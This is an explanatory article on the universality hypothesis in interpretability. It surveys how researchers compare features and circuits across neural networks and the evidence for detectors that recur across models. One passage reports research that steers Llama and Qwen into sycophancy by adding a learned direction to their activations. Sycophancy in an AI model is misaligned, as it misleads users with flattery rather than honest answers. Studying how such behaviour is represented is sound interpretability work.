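# The universality hypothesis: do independently trained neural networks learn the same features and circuits?

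## What does the universality hypothesis say?

The universality hypothesis is the claim that separately trained neural networks develop similar internal parts. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained network does by analyzing its internal computation. Researchers have found detectors for curved lines in many image models, and in many language models they have found "induction heads", components that help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in its input. These parts developed during training without anyone designing them. Because training starts from random numbers, a second run might not produce them again.

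*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the hypothesis its best-known wording, though researchers were already discussing the idea under the name "convergent learning".

### Units, features and circuits

A neural network is a mathematical function containing a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. It computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers from the layer before and turns it into a new list, until the last layer gives the output: a label for an image, perhaps, or a probability for every word that might come next. One position in such a list is a unit (most papers write "neuron"; in image models a "channel" is one unit repeated across the picture). The number that a unit produces for a particular input is its activation. If h is the incoming list, a typical unit computes

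activation = σ(w · h + b)

which means that it multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function σ. In many networks σ just replaces negative totals with zero.

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many steps to give better outputs on a large set of examples. Engineers choose the architecture (the number of layers, their width and how they connect), the data and the training procedure, but they don't set the final weights themselves. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights and the other random elements of a run. Changing only the seed produces a network with the same architecture and training data but a different starting point.

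Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps and updates a list of numbers for each token's position. Blocks of ordinary units process each position separately, while attention heads carry information between positions. For each position, a head computes a weight for every earlier position and adds in a mixture of their information based on those weights. An induction head is an attention head that has learned to pick out the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token.

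A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. A single unit often represents more than one feature. In InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied most closely, one unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to excite it as strongly as possible, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, which shows that the unit isn't responding to some subtle resemblance among the three. Units like this are called polysemantic.

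For this reason researchers usually define a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A direction assigns a fixed weight to each unit, and a single unit is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. If h(x) is the layer's activations on input x and φ is the direction, the strength of the feature is the dot product φ · h(x). In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require a causal link, meaning that pushing the activations along the direction should change the model's behaviour in the way the concept suggests.

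Directions could also explain polysemantic units. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has units if a little interference between them is acceptable, which is called superposition. InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer, but the next layer spreads the car feature over units that mostly detect dogs. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic units can arise even when a network has enough units to give every feature its own. Whatever causes polysemantic units, two networks could represent exactly the same features even if no unit in one had a counterpart in the other.

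A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that carry out a computation. InceptionV1's car detector draws on window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and wheel detectors in the lower part. Its curve detectors build on cruder curve detectors one layer earlier. The weights from an earlier detector to a later one of the same orientation form a five-by-five grid in which the positive values trace a curve, while earlier detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the later one. Someone who knows what the features are can work out from the weights how the circuit performs its computation.

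### The third claim

Olah and colleagues put forward three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, and that both features and circuits can be studied and understood rigorously. The third is universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

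They printed these beside three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Modern biology still accepts two of them, that the cell is the unit of structure in living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block. The third was that cells form freely, much as crystals do. *Once upon a time the cell membranes* (Lombard, 2014) describes the supposed process, in which part of a formless substance, the cytoblastema, coagulates into a nucleolus, and more material gathers around it to form a nucleus and then a cell. By the 1850s biologists were abandoning this account because they had seen that cells come from the division of other cells. But Lombard credits the mistaken model with helping to set off the debates about cell multiplication that occupied tissue researchers for the rest of the century. The comparison was meant to show that a strong claim can be worth stating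 even if it may turn out to be as wrong as Schwann's third.

Universality was also the claim for which Olah and colleagues had the least evidence. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was a couple of simple visual features that kept appearing in different image models. They said better evidence would require establishing what a feature is in one network and then finding the same feature in another. A correlation between units in the two networks is not enough, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies will be active on many of the same pictures without being the same feature. Showing that two networks share a circuit is harder still, because the same pattern of weights must connect the same features in both.

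According to Olah and colleagues, research on circuits could continue if universality turned out to be false, but it would become a different kind of research. It could not continue if either of their other two claims failed. They asked readers to imagine a world in which every species had cells with its own unrelated set of organelles, and to consider whether anyone there would study cells in general or only the cells of a few important species. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of models that matter to society and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons carry over from one model to another and others have to be learned again.

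In later work, researchers consider how the same two possibilities affect where to spend effort. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, note that people study small networks in the hope that their findings will transfer to the large ones in actual use. Without universality, they argue, that hope is weak, and it makes more sense to build automated tools that work directly on large models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, reason similarly and add that even if only some features are common to many models, those are probably more fundamental and should be studied first.

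### Strong and weak universality

Olah and colleagues' wording of the hypothesis does not specify how much has to recur across networks. Chughtai and colleagues distinguished two versions. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in every network trained in a similar way. Weak universality holds that networks draw on a common family of features and circuits, but which ones each network learns is partly arbitrary.

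Suppose that six different features would each help with some task, and that a network needs only two of them. Under strong universality, every network learns the same two. Under weak universality, one network might learn the first and fourth, while an otherwise identical network trained from a different seed learns the second and fifth. A network that solved the task with a feature outside the six would count against both versions. In this example, the useful features are known in advance. Nobody has such a list for ordinary language or images, so it is hard to say what would refute the weak version there.

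If strong universality is true, a careful analysis of one network applies to every similar network. If only the weak version is true, the analysis shows which features and circuits that network learned, but not which others it could have learned. Chughtai and colleagues argue that a periodic table might still be possible in that case. The metaphor arguably suits the weak version better, since the chemist's table lists the elements that substances can be made of without implying that every substance contains all of them.

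Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, restate the weak and strong versions as formal hypotheses. In the weak version, the specific features and circuits can vary with the seed, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings of a training run, such as step size). In the strong version, the same core features and circuits arise in all networks trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques. Olah and colleagues had written "across models and tasks", without limiting the claim to similar tasks, data and techniques, so the hypothesis that people now test is often narrower than the original.

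### The same in what respect?

Gurnee and colleagues note that universality always concerns some change in the model, the data or the training. The model may differ in seed, size, hyperparameters or architecture. The data may differ in amount, order or content. Training may differ in the objective, the optimisation method or any later fine-tuning. They take a change of seed to be the smallest of these, so comparing models that differ only in seed gives a rough upper limit on universality. Parts that these models do not share are unlikely to appear in models that differ more.

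They also distinguish four levels of description at which two networks might be the same, similar to the levels of analysis David Marr introduced in neuroscience.

| Level | What has to agree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | input-output behaviour | two models make the same next-token predictions |
| Algorithmic | the steps of the computation | transformers trained to sort strings all learn one sorting method |
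| Representational | the information present | every model represents a token's absolute position in the text |
| Implementation | the individual parts | several models each have an induction head, or a unit specialised for French |

Agreement at any of these levels comes in degrees, and agreement at one does not guarantee agreement at the next. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates as input and returns the pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's entire behaviour. Plotting an internal unit's activation at every pixel gives a picture of that unit's behaviour too. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search that evolves networks without a fixed target, and the other came from ordinary training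 with the skull as its target. The two networks are functionally the same because their outputs match, but their internal units look nothing alike. The evolved network is close to a unified and factored representation, the paper's term for one that has a single mechanism for each aspect of the image and little interference between mechanisms. In the trained network, the same aspects are split into redundant pieces and entangled with unrelated ones.

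This means we cannot infer directly from two networks' matching behaviour that their internals also match. It does not refute strong universality, which covers only networks trained in a similar way, because evolution and ordinary training are very different procedures.

At the algorithmic level, saying that two networks learned "the same algorithm" assumes that each network has a single algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). For each of two candidate algorithms, they checked whether changing a step of the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding units. Both candidates passed perfectly, each at several places in the network. If one network can pass the tests for two different algorithms,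 a finding that two networks share an algorithm depends partly on which algorithms the researcher tested.

Circuits may be universal in some respects but not others. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs, such as loops and imports. For each construct, he measured how much of the responding circuitry was specific to the construct rather than just its keyword. The two models ranked the constructs in a moderately similar order (correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would be an identical order). But this specific circuitry was most prominent around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, and it developed differently from layer to layer. Wilam therefore finds universality in which constructs get their own circuitry, but not in where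 it sits or how it builds up across layers. With only two models, he cannot tell which difference between them explains the mismatch.

The terms "strong" and "weak" have also begun to change meaning. Barez and colleagues use "weak universality" for convergence on the same algorithms or computational patterns, however they are encoded, and "strong universality" for convergence of the internal representations themselves on a shared form. Their distinction is between levels, whereas Chughtai and colleagues were asking how much chance affects each network's selection. Networks whose layers all hold the same information in the same form, but whose circuits for using it differ, would support strong universality in the newer sense and contradict it in the older one. The older sense is more useful, if only because the levels already have names.

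### Regularity, assumption or theory

People who rely on the hypothesis also disagree, mostly without saying so, about what kind of claim it is. Some read it as an empirical regularity that may hold at some levels and under some variations and fail elsewhere, so that measurement can settle each case. Chughtai and colleagues treat it as an open question of this kind.

On another reading, the hypothesis is a working assumption that researchers adopt because their work would be hard to justify without it. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls universality a "fundamental premise" of the field and says that without it the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed. Olah and colleagues were much less pessimistic about the possibility that the hypothesis is false. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) calls the hypothesis only a "useful organising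 heuristic" and says that nobody has specified it precisely enough to test. It proposes that two networks have the same features if some rotation of the activation space maps one network's set of directions onto the other's.

Universality may also work as an unstated theory that guides research without being tested, namely that the task and the data largely determine what a network learns. Barez and colleagues list universality among the unproven core hypotheses that have shaped the field's choice of methods. Gurnee and colleagues derive from it a strategy of looking for universal features in order to find the important ones. The strategy is reasonable, but a literature built on it would contain many recurring features even if most features did not recur. Researchers can test the regularity by counting matches between networks, and they can judge the assumption by how well the work based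 on it turns out. To detect an unstated theory, they would have to look at what researchers expected to find and which results they left out.

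## How can the insides of two networks be compared?

Unit 12 of one network doesn't generally correspond to unit 12 of another, even if the two networks differ only in their random seed. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change a network's behaviour, and the order that training produces is random. So researchers usually compare units by how they respond to the same inputs.

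Researchers feed the same n inputs to both networks and record the activations of one layer in each. The first network's activations form a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The second network's form a table Y, whose rows stand for the same inputs but which may have a different number of columns. Most methods then subtract each column's average from its entries. In an image model, a unit has an activation at every position in the picture, so researchers must choose whether to keep these values separate or average them.

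The next step is to decide which differences between X and Y to ignore. The order of the units should be ignored, and usually the overall scale should be too. People disagree about the rest. One argument for ignoring every reversible linear change is that the next layer starts by multiplying its incoming activations by weights, so one could mix and stretch the units of X in any reversible way, build the inverse into those weights, and get the same output. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue against ignoring all such changes. A score that does so gives the same value to every layer with at least as many units as there are inputs, so it is useless for wide layers and small datasets. They also observe that networks trained from different seeds have similar directions of largest variation, and a score that ignores stretching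 loses this information. They would ignore only rotations (here including reorderings and reflections) and a uniform change of scale.

The researcher then either tries to match parts of one network with parts of the other or computes a similarity score for the whole layer.

### Pairing units one by one

Li, Yosinski and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to compare the insides of networks in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a slightly modified AlexNet architecture. It has five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), which apply the same pattern detectors across the whole picture, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. The four networks differed only in their random starting weights and reached almost the same accuracy,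 classifying between 58.65% and 58.84% of validation images correctly.

For every pair of units in the same layer, one from each network, Li and colleagues computed the correlation of their activations over the validation images and all positions:

c = E[(x − μₓ)(y − μᵧ)] / (σₓ σᵧ)

Here x and y are the two units' activations, μ is a unit's mean activation, and σ is its standard deviation. A correlation of 1 means the units' activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Conv1 has 96 units, so the result is a 96-by-96 table of correlations.

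They then paired the units in two ways. One-to-one matching uses every unit exactly once and maximizes the total correlation. Best-partner matching, which they call "semi-matching", pairs each unit in the first network with its most highly correlated unit in the second, even if several units share a partner.

In conv1, the correlation between a unit and its best partner ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. The most correlated pairs responded to almost identical image patches, while the least correlated units had no single unit in the other network as a real counterpart. The two earliest layers matched best and conv4 matched worst. The share of units in the first network with no partner correlated above 0.5 in the second was 17% in conv1, 37% in conv2, 63% in conv3, 92% in conv4 and 75% in conv5.

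The two methods mostly chose the same pairs for well-matched units. Where they differed, one-to-one matching often chose a much worse partner. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units for human faces while the other uses five. One-to-one matching would then pair the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one, although both networks represent faces. Li and colleagues also repeated the matching with mutual information, which picks up nonlinear relations that correlation misses, and seven of the eight best conv1 pairs stayed the same.

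A unit with no match in the other network could still be predictable from several of that network's units together. Li and colleagues tested this by training a mapping that predicts each unit in one network as a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The mapping used an average of 4.7 units per prediction in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2, and in these layers a fairly strong penalty hardly increased the error. They concluded that small groups of units in different networks span the same subspaces, but that the individual units, which serve as basis vectors for those subspaces, differ between networks. The evidence covers only the first two layers. From conv3 onwards the predictions were poor even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the representations were unique to each network or the mapping had been trained poorly.

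### Scoring a whole layer

A small example shows how much can depend on the axes. Network A has two units, a₁ and a₂, which are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. Network B's two units are the same pair rotated by 45 degrees:

b₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2  b₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2

No information is lost, since a₁ = (b₁ − b₂)/√2 and a₂ = (b₁ + b₂)/√2. But the correlation of a₁ with b₁ is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the correlations of the other three pairs are also 0.71 or −0.71, so no pairing does better. A rotation that spreads each unit evenly over four others lowers the best correlation to 0.5, so every unit in such a layer would count as unmatched by the threshold above.

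Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) avoids this by comparing weighted sums of units. It looks for the weights w and s that make the sums Xw and Ys correlate as highly as possible, then for a second pair of sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With c units in the narrower layer, the usual score is the mean:

ρᵢ = max corr(Xwᵢ, Ysᵢ)  mean CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_c)/c

In the example, a₁ correlates perfectly with (b₁ − b₂)/√2 and a₂ with (b₁ + b₂)/√2, so the score is 1.

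Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks, is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. After centering, and up to a factor that cancels, YᵀX holds the covariance of every unit in one network with every unit in the other. The example has four such covariances, each 1/√2 or −1/√2, and their squares add up to 2. XᵀX has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √2, and so is that of YᵀY. The score is 2/(√2 · √2) = 1.

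CKA can also be read as a comparison of two tables, one for each network. Each table contains the dot products between the network's representations of every pair of inputs, which measure how similar those representations are. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centered tables. Rotating a layer doesn't change any of these dot products, so it doesn't change CKA either.

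The mutual nearest neighbours score goes further and keeps only which inputs lie close together. For each input i, let N_X(i) be the k inputs nearest to it in the first network and N_Y(i) the k nearest in the second. The score is the average overlap:

mNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) class this as a neighbourhood measure and CCA and CKA as spectral measures. They warn that any raw score needs a null baseline because chance alone can raise it. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a hybrid, a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both networks.

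Stretching has the opposite effect to rotation. Suppose network B has the original units a₁ and a₂, but with the second multiplied by ten. The covariances are now 1 and 10, whose squares add up to 101. The norms are √2 and about 100, so CKA is 101/141, or about 0.71.

| Network B's layer | Best unit correlations | Mean CCA | Linear CKA | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's units rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
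| A's second unit multiplied by ten | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | usually below 1 |

CKA falls because it weights directions by how much the activations vary along them, and the stretched unit dominates the second layer. For the same reason, two layers can have a high CKA even if they differ considerably in low-variance directions. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from two different random seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, shared mainly the directions with the most variance. The next-to-last layer had about ten of these, one for each category.

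Kornblith and colleagues also proposed a test for the similarity scores themselves. They trained ten networks of identical architecture from different seeds and checked whether each layer's most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 1.4% to 15.1% for several versions of CCA. On transformers, every score did clearly better than chance. The test assumes that layers at the same depth really are the most alike, which is already a mild form of universality. It does not assume that they are very alike in absolute terms, so it is better evidence that CKA can rank layers by similarity than that a score of 0.9 means "nearly the same".

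### Two verdicts from 2018

Before CKA came into use, two groups compared image classifiers trained from different seeds and came away with very different impressions.

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) used a measure called subspace match. A set of units in one network matches a set in the other if every unit in either set nearly equals a weighted sum of the units in the other set. "Nearly" means that the difference, treated as a vector over all inputs, is at most a fraction ε of the length of the unit's own vector. The algorithm starts with all the units in both layers, removes any that the units left in the other layer can't reproduce this closely, and repeats until no more units fail. The score is the share of units that remain.

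They trained five networks of each architecture. Most convolutional layers had very low scores, which were almost zero in deep networks. Layers near the input and output sometimes scored higher. They attributed this to the networks receiving the same images and being trained to produce the same labels. They left open whether the networks really learn different representations or subspace match is a poor measure.

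Rotation can't explain this result, since rotated units span the same subspace and would score 1. The score is severe because it counts each unit as either matched or unmatched. Suppose each network can predict 90% of the variance of every unit in the other. The prediction error then has √0.1, or about 0.32, of the unit's length. With any tolerance below that, every unit fails and the score is zero, even though the correlation between each unit and its prediction is √0.9, or about 0.95.

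Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, also blamed the measure, but his argument only weakly supports that conclusion. He gives an example of two-unit networks that supposedly produce identical outputs even though their hidden layers have no match. But with the weights he prints, the first network returns (0, 0) for the input (1, 1) and the second returns (1, 1). He adds that the two hidden layers span isomorphic spaces because both spaces are lines. All lines are isomorphic, however, so by this standard almost any two layers would count as the same.

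Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, reached a friendlier verdict with a modified CCA. They had noticed that many of the CCA directions in a layer went on changing long after the network's accuracy had levelled off, and they took these to be noise. They therefore replaced the plain mean with a weighted one:

similarity = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |hᵢ · zⱼ|

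Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum that CCA finds and zⱼ is the activity of unit j, so a sum counts for more if it accounts for more of the units' activity. In experiments with groups of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, wide networks were more alike than narrow ones. Networks trained on the true labels were also more alike in their later layers than networks trained to memorise random labels. The memorising networks resembled one another no more than they resembled those trained on true labels.

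Much of the disagreement between Morcos and colleagues and Wang and colleagues comes from differences in what they measured. Two networks' layers can share a component that carries most of their activity while every unit also has some activity unique to its own network. Weighted CCA will then be high and subspace match close to zero. Morcos and colleagues also averaged each unit's activity over all positions in the image, whereas Wang and colleagues sampled individual positions, so only the second study's similarity scores fell when units responded to the same thing at different positions. The more favourable verdict of Morcos and colleagues was also mostly relative, since they called the solutions in later layers "quite diverse" even for networks trained on true labels.

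### Connecting one network to another

All these measures describe activations without regard to what the rest of the network does with them. Model stitching, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2015, takes that into account. The researcher takes the lower layers of network B and the upper layers of network A, freezes both, and trains only a thin connecting layer s between them. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as

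penalty = loss(upper A ∘ s ∘ lower B) − loss(A)

with the best s that training can find. The connecting layer has to be simple, for instance one linear map that it applies at every position, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched in the lower layers of an untrained network, and the penalty was high, especially when the join came late.

When pairs of CIFAR-10 networks trained from different seeds were stitched together, the stitched network's error was close to that of the originals at every layer. Bansal and colleagues also stitched a network that had learned its features without labels to one trained with labels. The penalty never exceeded 3%, while the CKA of the same layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. To explain how stitching can work well when CKA is low, they imagine a layer with a thousand extra units that produce random noise.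 The noise lowers CKA, but a connecting layer can drop it. Unlike CKA, stitching also depends on which network supplies the lower layers. Lower layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved the performance of a network trained on 10,000.

A successful stitch may not show that two networks are similar. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) connected a late layer of one small image network to a much earlier layer of another and still got high accuracy. They suspect that the connecting layer finds activations that happen to produce the right answers but differ from the representation the receiving layers normally work with. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) makes the related point that the mapping needs to produce only a small set of activations sufficient for the behaviour, so it can succeed even when the two networks perform the task in different ways.

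One response is to train the connecting layer to reproduce the receiver's usual activations instead of the right answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts the two methods. Matching activations makes stitching more like the scores for whole layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows mathematically that kernel alignment, the family of scores CKA belongs to, can be used to bound the error after stitching. Good stitching does not guarantee a high score, since the layer with a thousand noisy units stitches well but has a low CKA.

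### Comparing learned dictionaries

Because single units are often polysemantic, many researchers now compare features extracted by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations h as a sum of a few directions from a long list, its dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m, with most of the z equal to zero

The list usually has many more entries than there are units. Each dⱼ is a direction, and zⱼ is its strength on the current input. To compare two models, researchers can train an SAE on each, run both on the same text, and pair the entries whose strengths rise and fall together, as Li and colleagues did with units. The directions can't be compared directly because separately trained models have different activation spaces. An entry with no match is hard to interpret, however, because even two SAEs trained on the same model from different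 seeds do not find all the same entries.

A crosscoder removes the pairing step by learning one dictionary for several models at once. In the version that *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes, it reads all the models' activations on a token, computes a single list of strengths, and reconstructs each model's activations from that list using directions specific to the model. Training minimises the total error, Σₘ ‖hₘ − ĥₘ‖², where ĥₘ is the reconstruction for model m. Every entry thus has a direction in each model, and the lengths of these directions indicate who uses it. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use the ratio

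Rⱼ = ‖dⱼᴬ‖ / (‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖)

which is near 1 for an entry that only model A uses, near 0 for one that only B uses, and near 0.5 for a shared one.

The number of entries near 0.5 depends heavily on how the crosscoder was trained, so it can't be read directly as a degree of universality. An entry that serves both models reduces two errors at once, so ordinary training favours shared entries. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other, and the crosscoder consistently learned the exclusive ones later. When they compared two real language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, even the 500 entries most skewed towards Llama had a mean ratio of only 0.89. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* notes an opposite bias, in which a common penalty for keeping the strengths sparse can make shared features look specific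 to one model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken address this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. On the artificial data, this recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false alarms. It suits their aim of finding behaviour peculiar to one model, but the researcher has to choose the number of exclusive entries in advance.

### From correlation to cause

Olah and colleagues imagined a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector. Pictures of fur coats and hairless dogs would separate the two, but more photographs from ImageNet would not, because about a hundred of its categories are dog breeds.

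Olah and colleagues' work on curve detectors shows what a closer examination involves. They drew artificial curves with different orientations and backgrounds, and they rotated photographs until one detector stopped responding and the next one started. They also generated images to excite a unit, which establish a causal link because everything in such an image is there because it raised the unit's activation. They then read the circuit from its weights, checked which later units use the result, and set the weights of a replacement by hand, which behaved much like the original. Doing all this in two networks takes a lot of work for each feature.

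A quicker method is ablation, in which the researcher sets a unit or direction to zero, or to its average value, and records what the network now gets wrong. Removing a fur detector should make a classifier worse at recognizing cats and bears as well as dogs, while removing a dog-body detector should mostly affect dogs. If removing two highly correlated units causes such different errors, they are not the same feature. Similar errors are weaker evidence that two features match, because different mechanisms can have the same effect on the output. Removing a feature may also cause no new errors if the network has a spare copy of it.

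Ablation can also be used to check a similarity score. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture but various learning rates (the size of the training steps), and used CCA to group them into five clusters. Earlier work had grouped the same kind of networks by how well their accuracy held up as more and more units were deleted, and the two groupings matched almost perfectly. This is good evidence that CCA reflects something about how these networks function, though only at the level of whole networks.

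Researchers can also add activity instead of removing it. Jiralerspong and Bricken first found, without using the crosscoder, a direction that makes Llama sycophantic when added to its activations. They then picked the crosscoder's shared entries whose Llama directions were closest to it, took a weighted average of the same entries' Qwen directions, and added the result to Qwen's activations. Qwen became sycophantic in a very similar way. The crosscoder had not simply stored the original direction as a single entry, since the closest entry had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with it.

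In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues extend the shared dictionary across layers to compare whole circuits in pairs of large vision models. The two models' circuits for recognising a particular class of object typically had a few hundred features in common, and these features alone gave 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in each model. The researchers also transferred a class from one model to the other without further training. But in each pair, hundreds more features were present in both models and belonged to only one model's circuit, so models that share a feature do not necessarily use it in the same circuit.

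## Which features and circuits have been found in more than one network?

The usual examples of universality are curve detectors in image models and induction heads in language models. Researchers know a great deal about how each works in a few networks, but much less about whether the versions in other networks work the same way. The evidence is much better for some examples than for others.

### Curve detectors

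Image models trained on natural photographs learn Gabor filters, small striped patches that respond to edges at a particular angle, in their first layer. Hardly anyone disputes that these filters recur across networks. Olah and colleagues argued that if later layers also contain meaningful features, it would be strange for only the first layer's features to recur.

Olah and colleagues' main example was a family of curve detectors in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each unit responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together the units cover all orientations. They also respond a little more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour. Olah and colleagues didn't count units that use curves to detect something else, such as a spiral or an hourglass, as curve detectors. They gave seven lines of evidence that the units in the family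 detect curves.

| Evidence | Result in InceptionV1 |
|---|---|
| Images generated to excite a unit | They reliably contain curves |
| Photographs that excite a unit | Strong responses go with curves in the expected orientation, moderate ones with imperfect or slightly rotated curves |
| Artificial curves | The unit responds only near its own orientation, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
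| Rotated photographs | As one unit's response fades, the unit for the next orientation takes over |
| Incoming weights | They amount to a readable procedure for detecting curves |
| Outgoing weights | Later units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the curve detectors as expected |
| Weights set by hand | The replacement behaves much like the original |

Each unit's incoming weights trace the curve it prefers, and they rotate with that curve's orientation from one unit to the next. Olah and colleagues could not rule out that a rare second kind of input also excites the units, and they did not know what many of the smaller weights were for. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) later worked out the algorithm in more detail from InceptionV1's weights and rebuilt it as an artificial network.

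All of this evidence comes from one network. To compare it with others, Olah and colleagues showed examples of curve detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image classifiers with different architectures. They also reported a couple of low-level features in InceptionV3, in models trained on Places365 (a collection of photographs of scenes) and in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch. They wrote that every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully had curve detectors. However, they did not repeat the seven tests in each model, and they called the cross-model evidence anecdotal.

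There is good reason to think that units responding to curves recur in convolutional image models, but much less evidence that the same circuit produces them each time. People may have found these units first partly because curves are easy to recognise in a picture of what a unit responds to.

### High-low frequency detectors

The second example in *Zoom In*, high-low frequency detectors, was less intuitive, and the researchers had not expected to find them. These units respond to fine texture (high spatial frequency) on one side, such as fur in sharp focus, and smoothness (low spatial frequency) on the other, such as a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a follow-up article by members of the same group, describes fifteen of them in InceptionV1's mixed3a layer, each with its own preferred orientation.

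High-low frequency detectors often respond where an object stands out against a blurred background, as with the latticework of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. They also respond to the text of a watermark, where no object ends, so they are not simply boundary detectors. Boundary detectors in the next layer use them heavily. Of the 20 units in that layer with the largest weights from high-low frequency detectors, eight help to detect boundaries of some kind.

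A network could build such a unit from earlier units that already have an orientation, or it could place two ingredients without an orientation side by side. To find out which, the researchers factorised the incoming weights. If W(c, p) is the weight from earlier unit c at position p, they approximated it as

W(c, p) ≈ H(c) · s_H(p) + L(c) · s_L(p)

where H and L say how much each earlier unit belongs to one of two groups, and s_H and s_L say where in the picture each group excites or inhibits the detector. One group turned out to respond to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, mostly regardless of their angle. The two spatial patterns were nearly opposites, with one group exciting the detector where the other inhibits it. The detectors therefore all use the same two ingredients, and only the arrangement differs.

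The researchers then found single units of this kind in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through their networks. When they factorised the weights in AlexNet and in slimmed-down versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, they again got a fine-texture group and a coarse-texture group.

This is better evidence than Olah and colleagues had for curve detectors across networks because it includes part of the circuit, but it is still limited. The method returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, so getting exactly two is not evidence by itself, though the method did not force the two to be fine and coarse. The researchers used artificial textures of known frequency to confirm what the groups respond to in InceptionV1, but relied on generated images in the other networks. For a version of AlexNet trained on scenes, they reported only candidate detectors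 in three orientations.

### A prediction about brains

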